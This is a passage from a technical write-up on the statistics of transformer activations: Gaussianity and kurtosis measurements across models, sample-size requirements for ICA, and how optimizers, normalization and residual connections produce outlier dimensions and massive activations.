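One token's coordinates can also look Gaussian when each coordinate is far from Gaussian across tokens. For example, let $g$ be a fixed vector of 1,000 draws from a Gaussian, and let each token's vector be $g$ or $-g$, chosen by a fair coin flip. Each token's coordinates look Gaussian, and so does the histogram that pools them over all tokens. But each coordinate takes only two values across tokens and has the lowest possible excess kurtosis.

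| Excess kurtosis | Gaussian with one large coordinate | Fixed pattern with a random sign |
|---|---|---|
| Over tokens, for each coordinate | 0 | −2 |
| Over coordinates, averaged over tokens | about 84 | about 0 |
| All entries pooled | about 244 | about 0 |

The figure of 84 is an average over tokens whose excess kurtosis varies widely. A token's excess kurtosis is near 0 when its large coordinate is near 0, and about 375 when that coordinate reaches 40.

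Fitting a named distribution to the pooled values doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the coordinates are Gaussian over tokens and their variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The characteristic function of the pooled values is then

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-v}\,e^{-v\omega^2/2}\,dv = \frac{1}{1+\omega^2/2},$$

which belongs to a Laplace distribution. Other distributions of the variances give a logistic distribution or Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. A perfect fit to any of these three is therefore compatible with activations that are jointly Gaussian.

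### Histograms and fits for GPT-2 and Pythia

*Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, shows histograms of GPT-2 Medium's residual stream after the attention blocks of layers 0 and 10. Each histogram pools the values across a sequence of tokens. Conjecture describes most of the values as nearly Gaussian, with a few extreme outliers in the tails. It attributes the nearly Gaussian shape partly to the central limit theorem. The post doesn't report kurtosis or a test of fit.

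An animation of GPT-2 Small in the same post shows the first 64 coordinates of the first 64 tokens. The outliers stay in the same two coordinates across tokens and layers, one positive and the other negative. A coordinate that stays near a large value on every token adds to the tail of a histogram that pools coordinates. But the large value doesn't raise that coordinate's own kurtosis over tokens, because the kurtosis formula subtracts the mean. So these histograms could have outliers even if every coordinate were Gaussian over tokens.

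Commenters on Conjecture's post disputed the word "Gaussian". One found that exponential decay fitted some of the curves well and a Gaussian did not, even without the outliers. Another recalled tails between $e^{-x^2}$ and $e^{-x}$, usually closer to $e^{-x}$, and suggested the logistic distribution as a better model. This second comment was an informal report of unpublished work, with no details of the models studied or sample sizes. A third commenter proposed a mixture of many Gaussians, one for each natural class of input, and noted that a mixture of Gaussians with the same mean and different variances can be exactly a t-distribution.

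The proposal of one Gaussian per class matters for ICA because if code and poetry, for example, have different Gaussian distributions, activations are non-Gaussian over tokens. The pooled histogram can look the same when activations are Gaussian over tokens and only the variances of the coordinates differ.

An analyst who followed up on these comments fitted a range of distributions to activations from three GPT-2 models and three Pythia models (a family of open models for research) with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. The models read sentences written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ten subjects in twelve styles. For Pythia, the logistic distribution and its close relatives fitted best in 85% of cases, and t-distributions with 2 to 3.7 degrees of freedom in 7.4%. For GPT-2, t-distributions with few degrees of freedom fitted best in 37% of cases, and logistic-type distributions in most of the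 rest.

For the pooled values, these fits support the reader who suggested a logistic distribution. The logistic distribution has an excess kurtosis of 1.2, a modest departure from a Gaussian. A t-distribution with four or fewer degrees of freedom has no finite fourth moment, so its sample kurtosis tends to grow with sample size, and a single published figure would mean little. But the analyst ignored which coordinate each value came from, so the fits don't show whether any direction is logistic over tokens. The analyst also found small secondary peaks on both sides of the main one. Coordinates with means far from 0 would produce such peaks, but rare groups of tokens could too.

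### Surveys of newer models

In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) plotted activations of Llama-3-8B on web text at layers 8, 16 and 24. The vectors entering the attention and MLP blocks had Gaussian-like histograms, while the intermediate vectors inside the blocks looked more like a Laplace distribution. They judged this by eye, with best-fitting curves drawn over the histograms. Pooling the values suited their purpose, because their method speeds up a model by setting every entry below a common threshold to zero, and that threshold depends only on what share of all the entries lies below it.

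Liu and colleagues mention one possible source of the Laplace shape. Multiplying a Gaussian vector by an independent Gaussian matrix, with equal variances, gives a generalized Laplace distribution. With thousands of coordinates, however, this distribution is nearly Gaussian. Each output is a Gaussian multiplied by the length of the input vector, which hardly varies when the vector has many comparable entries. For an input with $d$ coordinates, the excess kurtosis is $6/d$, or about 0.0015 when $d$ = 4,096. A visibly Laplacian histogram therefore needs another explanation, such as a few entries that dominate the vector's length. They also note that weights and activations are not independent in a real model.

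In *Expected Attention*, Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025) describe the hidden states of Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B as mostly normal, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. They also cite the histograms of Liu and colleagues to support a much stronger assumption, that the whole hidden-state vector is jointly Gaussian. A histogram of pooled entries cannot establish this, because a fixed pattern with a random sign can produce a Gaussian histogram without being jointly Gaussian.

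Their method predicts how strongly future tokens will attend to an earlier one, so that the model can delete stored data for tokens that will matter little. Attention compares a query vector $q$ from the current token with a key vector $k$ from an earlier one, and the prediction requires the average of $e^Y$, where $Y = q \cdot k/\sqrt{h}$ and $h$ is the length of the two vectors. If the cumulants of $Y$ exist and the series converges,

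$$\log \mathbb{E}[e^Y] = \mu_Y + \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{2} + \frac{c_3}{6} + \frac{c_4}{24} + \dots,$$

where $c_3$ is the skewness times $\sigma_Y^3$ and $c_4$ is the excess kurtosis times $\sigma_Y^4$. The Gaussian formula keeps only the first two terms. To check it, one would need the skewness and kurtosis of $Y$ over tokens, for each key. Devoto and colleagues instead compared predicted and actual attention scores on a sequence of 5,000 tokens and found a strong correlation. That is good evidence for the compression method, which only has to rank the keys, but it is weak evidence that the activations are Gaussian.

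*DartQuant* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian, for 1,000 activations sampled from each of five Llama models. The values are 87.7, 59.0 and 245.1 for the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, and 44.3 and 37.4 for the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. The paper's histograms count channels (coordinates), and the variance is close to 1 in every model, so the figures seem to describe normalized values pooled over coordinates. A Laplace distribution has an excess kurtosis of only 3, so the paper's description of the distribution as close to Laplacian may fit the bulk of the values but can't explain the high kurtosis.

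The pooled excess kurtosis of 87.7 could come entirely from unequal variances among coordinates. A jointly Gaussian vector with 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama 2 7B, would have this value if one coordinate had a standard deviation about 19.5 times that of the others. A few tokens with enormous values could also produce it. The pooled kurtosis doesn't distinguish these cases, so we can learn almost nothing from it about whether ICA would work on Llama 2.

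Coordinates have unequal variances in some models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports means and standard deviations for individual coordinates, along with the largest absolute activation, which is around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. In layers with very large activations, one or two principal components account for 50% to 90% of the variance, whereas in models without such activations it takes hundreds to reach that share. If one coordinate accounted for half the variance of a Gaussian vector with 1,500 coordinates, the excess kurtosis pooled over all coordinates would be about 1,120.

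None of these surveys reports kurtosis over tokens for individual directions. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) measures non-Gaussianity this way in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and its sampling method is a good starting point.

### How many tokens are enough

How precisely one can estimate excess kurtosis along a direction depends on whether one chooses the direction before looking at the data. For a direction chosen in advance and $T$ independent tokens, the standard error of the sample excess kurtosis is about $\sqrt{24/T}$ if the projections are Gaussian. With 10,000 tokens this is about 0.05, precise enough for most purposes.

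Sparse features need far more tokens. A feature active on 0.13% of tokens, like Arabic script in the earlier example, appears about 13 times in 10,000 tokens. The random error in a count of 13 is about 28%, and the kurtosis has a similar error because, for a rare on/off variable, it is roughly one divided by the frequency. With a million tokens, the error falls to about 3%. Both estimates assume independent tokens, but Arabic tokens come in long runs from a few documents, so the number of documents may matter more than the number of tokens.

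Searching for the most non-Gaussian direction, as ICA does, requires more tokens again. After whitening on a sample of $T$ tokens, the average squared length of the vectors is exactly $d$, so at least one token has a vector $z$ with squared length $d$ or more. Take the direction of that vector. The projections have variance 1, and this one token contributes at least $d^2/T$ to their fourth moment. Every dataset, including a purely Gaussian one, therefore has a direction whose kurtosis is at least

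$$\frac{d^2}{T}$$

on the scale where a Gaussian scores 3. GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates, so this floor is about 590 with 1,000 tokens and 0.59 with a million. For $d$ = 4,096 it takes about 17 million tokens to bring the floor down to 1.

A search can converge even when the sample is too small. Liu and Han fitted ICA to the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small after dividing each activation by its length, and accepted a fit once about 95% of its components had converged. They accepted 9 layers with 1,000 tokens, 6 with 10,000 and 10 with a million. With only 1,000 tokens for 768 coordinates, the algorithm can easily find directions that single out individual tokens. It maximizes a function that grows more slowly than the fourth power, which should make it less likely to choose such directions, but it is safer to search on one set of documents and measure the kurtosis on another.

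Repeated subsampling also helps. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) compares the largest activations from 5,000 texts with those from five subsamples of 1,000 texts and five of 2,000, in four models. The largest activations kept the same order of magnitude, which is reassuring for measuring peaks, but kurtosis needs closer agreement because doubling the largest value multiplies its fourth power by 16.

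### A sampling procedure

1. Choose one layer and one point in it, such as the residual stream after the MLP block. Draw token positions at random from many documents, and compute each activation with its preceding context. Liu and Han draw a million positions uniformly without replacement, from documents cut to 1,024 tokens. Keep the document, position and token alongside each vector, so that you can trace extreme values later.
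2. For every coordinate, compute the mean, standard deviation, skewness and excess kurtosis over tokens. Do the same for a few hundred random directions and for any directions of particular interest.
3. Compute the pooled kurtosis, then standardize each coordinate over tokens and compute it again. The second figure equals the average of the coordinates' own kurtoses. If the first is 244 and the second is 0, as in the Gaussian example, the first reflects only unequal scales.
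4. Repeat the calculation after removing the ten tokens with the longest vectors, and on random subsets of the documents. Run it both with and without dividing each vector by its length, since variation in length alone can create heavy tails.
5. Report the median and the range of the kurtosis over directions, with an error estimate from the document subsets. State the model, layer, text source, numbers of tokens and documents, any normalization, and whether a Gaussian scores 0 or 3.

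## Finding outlier dimensions and tracing them to training

An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream whose values are much larger than those of the other coordinates on many tokens. Almost nothing in a transformer's equations distinguishes one coordinate from another, which leaves two broad explanations for an outlier. The model may store some property of the text in that coordinate at an unusually large scale, or the training method may have made the coordinate large for reasons unrelated to the text. To tell these apart, researchers have retrained models on the same text with a different optimizer or architecture and checked whether the outliers still appear.

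### Detecting and counting outlier dimensions

In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues described these outliers in work on 8-bit quantization, reporting values up to 20 times larger than in any other coordinate. They initially counted any value above 6 in absolute size as an outlier. Elhage and colleagues applied this threshold to a model with 200 million parameters, over 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates (roughly 2% to 5%) exceeded the threshold at least once.

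The number of coordinates that ever cross a fixed threshold depends on the scale of the model's activations and on the sample size. A Gaussian coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 would exceed 6 in absolute value about eight times in those 131,072 tokens, so it would count as an outlier dimension. Elhage and colleagues checked that 6 picks out the extreme tails in their own models and that other thresholds give similar results, but there is no reason to expect 6 to suit another model.

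*BERT Busters* (2021) looks for outliers in the weights instead. Layer normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned bias, and the paper flags coordinates where both are more than three standard deviations from their means. The published BERT-medium model, with 512 coordinates, has two such outliers, and a copy the researchers trained from scratch has one. In the copy, the scales and biases began to diverge from their initial values after about 50,000 steps, so the outliers develop during training.

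Kurtosis over coordinates requires no threshold. Elhage and colleagues argue that if the model represents each feature along a random direction, the entries of a token's vector should look like Gaussian draws, with an excess kurtosis near 0. This is because a random direction can be generated by drawing $d$ independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling the result to length 1, and the token's vector is a weighted sum of such directions. In the 200-million-parameter model, the excess kurtosis was far higher. When they applied one fixed random rotation to the same activations, it fell almost exactly to 0 (3 on the scale they use). A high value therefore shows that the stored coordinates are special, but a value of 0 doesn't show that they are ordinary, because the entries could look Gaussian for other reasons.

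He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, use a different quantity that they also call kurtosis. Let $v_j$ be the mean square of coordinate $j$ over tokens. Their measure is

$$K = \frac{\operatorname{mean}(v^2)}{\operatorname{mean}(v)^2} = 1 + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(v)}{\operatorname{mean}(v)^2},$$

with means and variance taken over the $d$ coordinates. It equals 1 when all coordinates are equally large and approaches $d$ when one dominates, so subtracting 3 would make no sense here. For jointly Gaussian coordinates with mean 0, the pooled excess kurtosis derived earlier equals $3(K-1)$, so a high $K$ is no evidence that any coordinate is non-Gaussian over tokens.

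Neither kind of kurtosis gives the number of outliers. With 768 coordinates, a $K$ of 61 could mean that twelve or thirteen equally large coordinates dominate the vector, or that one coordinate supplies 28% of the total mean square. A better way to count outliers is to compute each coordinate's root mean square over many tokens and list the coordinates whose values are far above the median.

### Testing LayerNorm and numerical precision

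Elhage and colleagues tested LayerNorm first, because it is the one operation in a standard transformer's forward pass that clearly depends on the choice of coordinates. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and then gives each coordinate its own learned scale. They replaced it with a version that does not subtract the mean and has one learned scale $\alpha$ for the whole vector:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \alpha\, \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i x_i^2}} .$$

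This operation gives equivalent results in any rotated basis. The new model performed as well as the original, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails. Outliers can therefore form without the learned scales that *BERT Busters* uses to find them.

Another possible explanation was floating-point precision. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues took the trained model with the modified normalization and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The rotation would have no effect in exact arithmetic, and with floating-point rounding it raised the loss very slightly on average, by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. The finished model therefore doesn't need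 its large values to lie in particular coordinates.

Rounding could still matter during training, when gradients also vary greatly in size. So they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream.

In the shared-rotation model, every layer applies the same rotation when it reads from the stream and reverses that rotation when it writes back, so the layers' weights use different coordinates from the stream between layers. Excess kurtosis in the stream was almost exactly 0, but rotating the activations into the weights' coordinates gave tails about as heavy as those in the original model.

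In the independent-rotations model, every read and write has its own random rotation, so no two layers use the same coordinates. The stream again had an excess kurtosis near 0, but this time the activations in each layer's own coordinates had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. The layers seem to build up outliers together by writing to the same coordinates, and a single layer seems unable to produce large ones alone.

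Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original. If training relied on the outliers to avoid rounding errors, forcing the layers to work in unrelated coordinates should have raised the loss. Elhage and colleagues consider the case against floating-point precision as the cause of the outliers strong but not conclusive.

The remaining suspect was Adam, the optimizer used to train most transformers. An optimizer turns the gradient of the loss into a change in the weights. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and changes the weight by

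$$-\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Because the division happens separately for each weight, the result depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Take two weights with gradient $(3,\ 0.1)$. On the first step, $m/\sqrt v$ is just the sign of each entry, so Adam moves both weights by the same amount. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about $(2.19,\ 2.05)$, and Adam moves equally along the two new axes. Rotated back, this changes only the first of the original weights. Ordinary gradient descent would make the same change in either system.

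This fits the rotation experiments, since the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates of the stored weights. The example shows that Adam treats coordinates specially, but not that it should make a few of them very large. Elhage and colleagues did not train a model with another optimizer, and they acknowledge that an unidentified mechanism could be involved.

### Replacing the optimizer

*From Attention to Activation* compares GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters trained using Adam, RMSProp (which keeps only $v$), and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not rescale individual weights. It also introduces OrthoAdam, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, applies Adam's rule to the result, and rotates the update back. If the outliers arise because Adam works in the coordinates in which the weights are stored, OrthoAdam should prevent them.

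The first five models in the table share two architectural changes: a single normalization scale and softmax-1, a version of attention that lets a head give almost no weight to any token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Optimizer and architecture | Excess kurtosis over coordinates | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 137.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 67.5 | 27.4 |
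| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer training | 2.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer training | 0.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 0.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 320.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam, one RMSNorm scale per coordinate | 377.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam, LayerNorm | 185.4 | 26.6 |

The comparison between Adam and OrthoAdam is strong evidence for the optimizer explanation. The architecture, text and number of steps are the same, and the perplexities differ by only 0.2, but the excess kurtosis falls from 137 with Adam to 0 with OrthoAdam.

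The last three models show that changing the optimizer is not enough. The outliers return when each coordinate has its own normalization scale, even though removing those scales did not eliminate them under Adam. It seems that either the optimizer or the normalization can make a coordinate an outlier, so preventing outliers requires changing both.

The results with ordinary softmax fit this account less well. Massive activations on the first token may account for part of the 320. In longer runs with the 130-million-parameter GPT-2, OrthoAdam with ordinary softmax gave an excess kurtosis of 443 on the first token but 17 on later tokens. In a Llama 2 model of the same size, switching to OrthoAdam alone left excess kurtosis on later tokens at about 167, and switching to softmax-1 alone didn't lower it either. Making both changes reduced it to 3.9. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim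 that outlier coordinates and excessive attention to the first token are unrelated.

He et al. reached a similar conclusion with different experiments. They increased Adam's $\epsilon$, which weakens the effect of dividing by $\sqrt v$, and the outliers shrank. Lowering the learning rate also shrank them. They also tried SOAP, an optimizer that applies Adam's rule in rotated coordinates computed from the gradients. In a 125-million-parameter model with standard normalization, SOAP reduced $K$ from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80.

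Architecture also mattered in their experiments. They built an "Outlier Protected" block that has no normalization layers, gives each block's output less weight when adding it to the stream, and uses a separate mechanism to control the size of the attention scores. With 1.2 billion parameters and ordinary AdamW (a common variant of Adam), this model matched the standard one at a perplexity of 13.9, while its $K$ was up to four orders of magnitude lower and peaked at around 20. At 7 billion parameters, $K$ averaged more than 600 across layers in the standard model and stayed below 10 in the protected one, with similar loss. He and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization before each block and optimizers that rescale each weight separately.

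They also found a link between outliers and similarity among tokens. Put $n$ token vectors into the rows of a matrix $X$. The squared entries of $X^\top X$, which compares coordinates, have the same sum as those of $XX^\top$, which compares tokens. If every vector has the same length, it follows that

$$K \le d \times \text{mean squared cosine similarity between tokens}.$$

With 768 coordinates, a $K$ of 384 requires a mean squared cosine of at least one half, so many token vectors must be nearly parallel or antiparallel. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, $K$ peaked above 1,000 in the same layer where the average similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8. In such a layer, much of each vector is the same on every token, and a constant component can't represent a source that varies with the text. But He and colleagues report that subtracting each coordinate's mean makes no qualitative difference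 to $K$, so the outlier coordinates must also vary more than the others.

### Removing residual connections

Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, put more of the blame on the residual connection itself, which adds each block's output to the existing vector. Their residual-free transformer replaces the vector with the block's output. In simplified form, the two updates are

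$$x_{\text{new}} = x + W\phi(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{\text{new}} = W\phi(x),$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate and $W$ is a weight matrix.

Their first relevant lemma says that dense mixing shrinks excess kurtosis by a factor of about $d$. One output coordinate without the residual term is $y = \sum_i a_i u_i$, where $u_i$ is coordinate $i$ of $\phi(x)$ and the weights satisfy $\sum_i a_i^2 = 1$. Assume that the $u_i$ are independent and have mean 0, variance 1 and the same excess kurtosis $\kappa$. The formula for sums from the first section then gives

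$$\kappa_y = \kappa \sum_i a_i^4 .$$

If the mixing is dense, each $a_i^2$ is about $1/d$, and $\kappa_y \approx \kappa/d$. Applying GELU, a common choice for $\phi$, to a Gaussian gives an excess kurtosis of about 3.1, which mixing over 768 coordinates would reduce to 0.004. Orthogonal weights alone don't guarantee this reduction. The identity matrix is orthogonal but mixes nothing, so it leaves the kurtosis unchanged.

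A second lemma covers the residual update. The old coordinate $x_j$ passes into the sum without being mixed, so its kurtosis does not shrink by $1/d$. If $x_j$ has variance 1 and excess kurtosis $\kappa$, and the block adds a term with variance $m$, the result is

$$\kappa_y \approx \frac{\kappa}{(1+m)^2},$$

plus a term of order $1/d$. For $m = 0.5$, the excess kurtosis falls by a factor of 2.25, compared with 768 for dense mixing.

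The formula still predicts that kurtosis will decline. A 24-layer transformer has 48 blocks. If each added an independent, nearly Gaussian term with half the variance of the original vector, the original kurtosis would fall by a factor of $25^2 = 625$. Ji and colleagues write that residual connections can amplify non-Gaussianity, but their lemma shows only that these connections slow its decline. The growth during training must come from something the lemma leaves out, such as layers that repeatedly write to the same coordinates.

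The independence assumption is the weakest. Ji and colleagues call it a mean-field approximation (one that ignores dependence between coordinates) and note that normalization itself makes coordinates dependent. In the earlier example of Gaussian entries that share a random factor, dense mixing leaves the excess kurtosis at 1.08 however large $d$ is. The equal-variance assumption also excludes outlier dimensions. If one input coordinate supplied half the variance of every output, each output would keep a quarter of that coordinate's excess kurtosis.

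Their analysis of training compares two simplified optimizers. Sign gradient descent, a stand-in for Adam, changes every weight by the same amount, using only the gradient's sign to set the direction. Spectral gradient descent, a stand-in for newer optimizers such as Muon and Shampoo, keeps the gradient matrix's singular vectors and sets its singular values to 1. If $W$ starts out nearly orthogonal, one spectral step changes $WW^\top$ by at most order $\eta$. The bound for a sign step is of order $\eta\sqrt d + \eta^2 d$, and for $d$ = 768 the first term is about 28 times $\eta$. This suggests that Adam destroys orthogonal mixing faster, though comparing upper bounds does not prove it.

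Ji and colleagues trained 24-layer models with 194 million parameters and 768 coordinates on about 13 billion tokens. In the cleanest comparison, two models had the same orthogonal initialization, learning rate, attention scaling and optimizer (KL Shampoo), but only one had residual connections. After 50,000 steps, the mean excess kurtosis across layers was 115.35 with residual connections and 0.01 without them. The optimizer also had a large effect. In a residual model with the default initialization, excess kurtosis reached 23,142 under AdamW and 186 under KL Shampoo. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 0.449 with AdamW and 0.452 with KL Shampoo.

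The excess kurtosis of a single token with 768 coordinates can't exceed about 763, so the value of 23,142 must come from pooling many tokens. A few massive activations could account for much of it. We should be equally cautious about the value of 0.01, because the earlier example of a fixed pattern with a random sign also has a pooled excess kurtosis near 0.

Removing the residual connections also slightly lowered average accuracy. Ji and colleagues' residual-free model scored 0.435, compared with 0.452 for their best residual model, though they trained only one model per setting. Residual-free models are also difficult to train. With AdamW and orthogonal initialization, the best stable run had a loss of 6.48 after 20,000 steps, compared with 2.67 for the full recipe. The residual-free model did better once weights were quantized to 8 bits and activations to 6, scoring 0.414 compared with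 0.348 for the residual model with KL Shampoo.

### Pretraining large models without outliers

Most of these experiments used small models or short training runs. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and kept its residual connections. They made three changes:

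- Muon replaces Adam for all weights except the embeddings. It approximately sets the singular values of each update to 1, so it doesn't rescale individual weights.
- Each normalization layer has a single learned scale.
- A learned matrix after the embedding layer, and another before the output layer, spread any large values from the embeddings over many coordinates. After training, one can merge these matrices into their neighbors.

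A comparison of smaller-budget versions, each trained on 100 billion tokens, tested which changes mattered. Training with Adam gave an excess kurtosis of 1,818.56 and an average benchmark score of 41.5. With Muon but neither architectural change, the score was the same and the excess kurtosis was still 1,575.12. Adding one of the architectural changes to Muon reduced the excess kurtosis to 66.69, and adding the other instead reduced it to 703.23. With all three changes, the excess kurtosis was 0.04, the benchmark score was 41.4, and perplexity was slightly better than under Adam (11.2 instead of 11.4).

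If Adam's treatment of the main weight matrices were the only cause of the outliers, switching those matrices to Muon should have removed most of the tail, but that change alone did not. The embeddings still used Adam, but a version that used Muon for them too had an excess kurtosis of 361.35. Per-coordinate normalization scales and the embeddings evidently also contribute. Still, the combined recipe is clear evidence that a residual transformer can avoid outliers with almost no loss in quality.

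The full trillion-token model remained free of outliers, and the recipe increased training time by about 2%. With weights and activations quantized to 4 bits, the model scored 35.7 on average over ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for an Adam-trained model. It still had attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever their content, so sinks don't require outliers.

Changing the attention mechanism has a less certain effect. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares Qwen3-1.7B, which uses softmax attention, with GLA-1.3B, which uses linear attention. GLA's weights have lower kurtosis, but its activation kurtosis fluctuates about as much as Qwen's during training. The models also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of softmax, but it does show that lower weight kurtosis doesn't guarantee steadier activation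 kurtosis.

### Outlier dimensions as evidence of sources

Changing the optimizer does not change the text or its hidden variables. If a heavy tail over coordinates nearly vanishes under another optimizer while the loss stays the same, predicting the text equally well does not require that tail, so the tail is weak evidence of a source in the text. An excess kurtosis of 1,800 in an Adam-trained model is therefore mostly evidence about how the model was trained.

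The coordinate may still carry information. *S2D* (2026), a paper on reducing activation outliers, attributes meaning to the dominant singular directions of weight matrices but considers their extreme singular values mainly a product of optimization. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) argues that outlier dimensions are useful because they favor frequent tokens. Token frequency is a real property of text, so an outlier dimension that tracks it would be meaningful. However, it would be a poor candidate for an independent source, because frequent tokens differ from rare ones in many other ways, including grammatical role and length.

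Removing an outlier dimension also doesn't necessarily remove a source. Suppose one model stores a source $s$ as $20s$ in a single coordinate, while another stores it as $s$ along a direction spread over all coordinates. Kurtosis over coordinates can be very large in the first model and near 0 in the second. But the projection onto the source's direction has the same kurtosis over tokens in both, because rotation and rescaling don't change the shape of its distribution. Whitening removes differences in scale before ICA begins, so a coordinate's large scale alone doesn't help ICA find a source.

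If an outlier dimension also has high kurtosis over tokens, it is useful to compare training methods. Park and colleagues have released checkpoints of their outlier-free model, so one could look there for a direction that responds to the same tokens. A non-Gaussian direction that appears under both Adam and an outlier-free recipe, trained on comparable text, is much more likely to reflect the text than one that appears only under Adam.

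## Separating massive activations from the rest of the data

A massive activation is an enormous value that appears at a fixed coordinate on only a few tokens, such as the first one in a text, whereas an outlier dimension is large on many tokens. One token per thousand with a massive activation can raise a coordinate's excess kurtosis, computed over tokens, from 0 to several hundred, so an analyst needs to find these tokens before interpreting a heavy tail.

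*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic account of massive activations. It calls an activation massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same layer's output. For a short sentence, a middle layer of Llama 2 7B outputs about 40,000 values, of which at most four are massive. The largest is about 2,600, and the median is 0.2. In Llama 2 70B, the largest values exceed 15,000.

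### Coordinates and tokens

In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first period or newline. In Llama 2 13B, they appear in coordinates 2100 and 4743, only on the first token. Mixtral-8x7B also has them on other delimiters and on words such as "and" and "of".

Sun, Chen and colleagues checked whether the coordinates with massive activations are also outlier dimensions. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if it exceeded 6 in absolute value on more than 6% of tokens and in more than 25% of layers, in over 90 of 100 sequences. The two Llama 2 models have 10 and 25 outlier dimensions, none of which contains a massive activation. The looser count in the previous section, which includes any coordinate that ever exceeds 6, would have included the coordinates with massive activations.

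Which tokens have massive activations also depends on whether the text starts with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a special marker that many models expect. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) shows that in Mistral-7B the massive activations are on the first period when there is no BOS token, and move to the BOS token when there is one. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found them in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models only when the text started with a BOS token. It also found them on content words such as "polished" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models, so it is safer to check each model than to rely on a list of typical tokens.

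### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

Massive activations vary little relative to their size. Over 100 sequences, the two largest in Llama 2 7B had means of 2,556.8 and −1,507.0 and standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0. But ordinary activations in the same layer have a standard deviation of around 0.5, and 141 is hundreds of times larger, so the variation in massive activations could in principle carry a lot of information.

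Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations in Llama 2 7B with their means at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity stayed at 5.47 on one text collection and rose by at most 0.02 on two others. Setting the same few values to zero instead made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Zeroing an equal number of median-sized activations did no harm. So the model needs these values but hardly uses their variation, and they work like a constant bias term.

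Owen and colleagues repeated both interventions on many more models, with a BOS token at the start of each text. These are some of the perplexities on WikiText:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,440.82 | 7.26 |
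| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |

Not all models therefore depend on massive activations, and Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which ones do. The result for the mean held up much better, though they used separate means for first tokens and all other tokens because the two groups differ greatly in scale. "Constant" here means constant within a group, so the value can still differ between a first token and a period.

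### The quadratic amplifier

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these values arise in Llama and Qwen models. An early MLP block (also called a feed-forward block) creates them. Let $h$ be the block's normalized input, a vector of length $\sqrt d$. Coordinate $k$ of the output is

$$y_k = \sum_i W_{ki}\;\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

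where $g_i$, $u_i$ and $W_{ki}$ are learned weights. SiLU is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to $z$ for large positive ones. If $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) \approx z$ for the terms that matter, each $y_k$ is a sum of products of two linear functions of $h$, so it is quadratic. In the massive coordinates of Llama 2 7B, a single direction $s$ dominates this quadratic function:

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta ,$$

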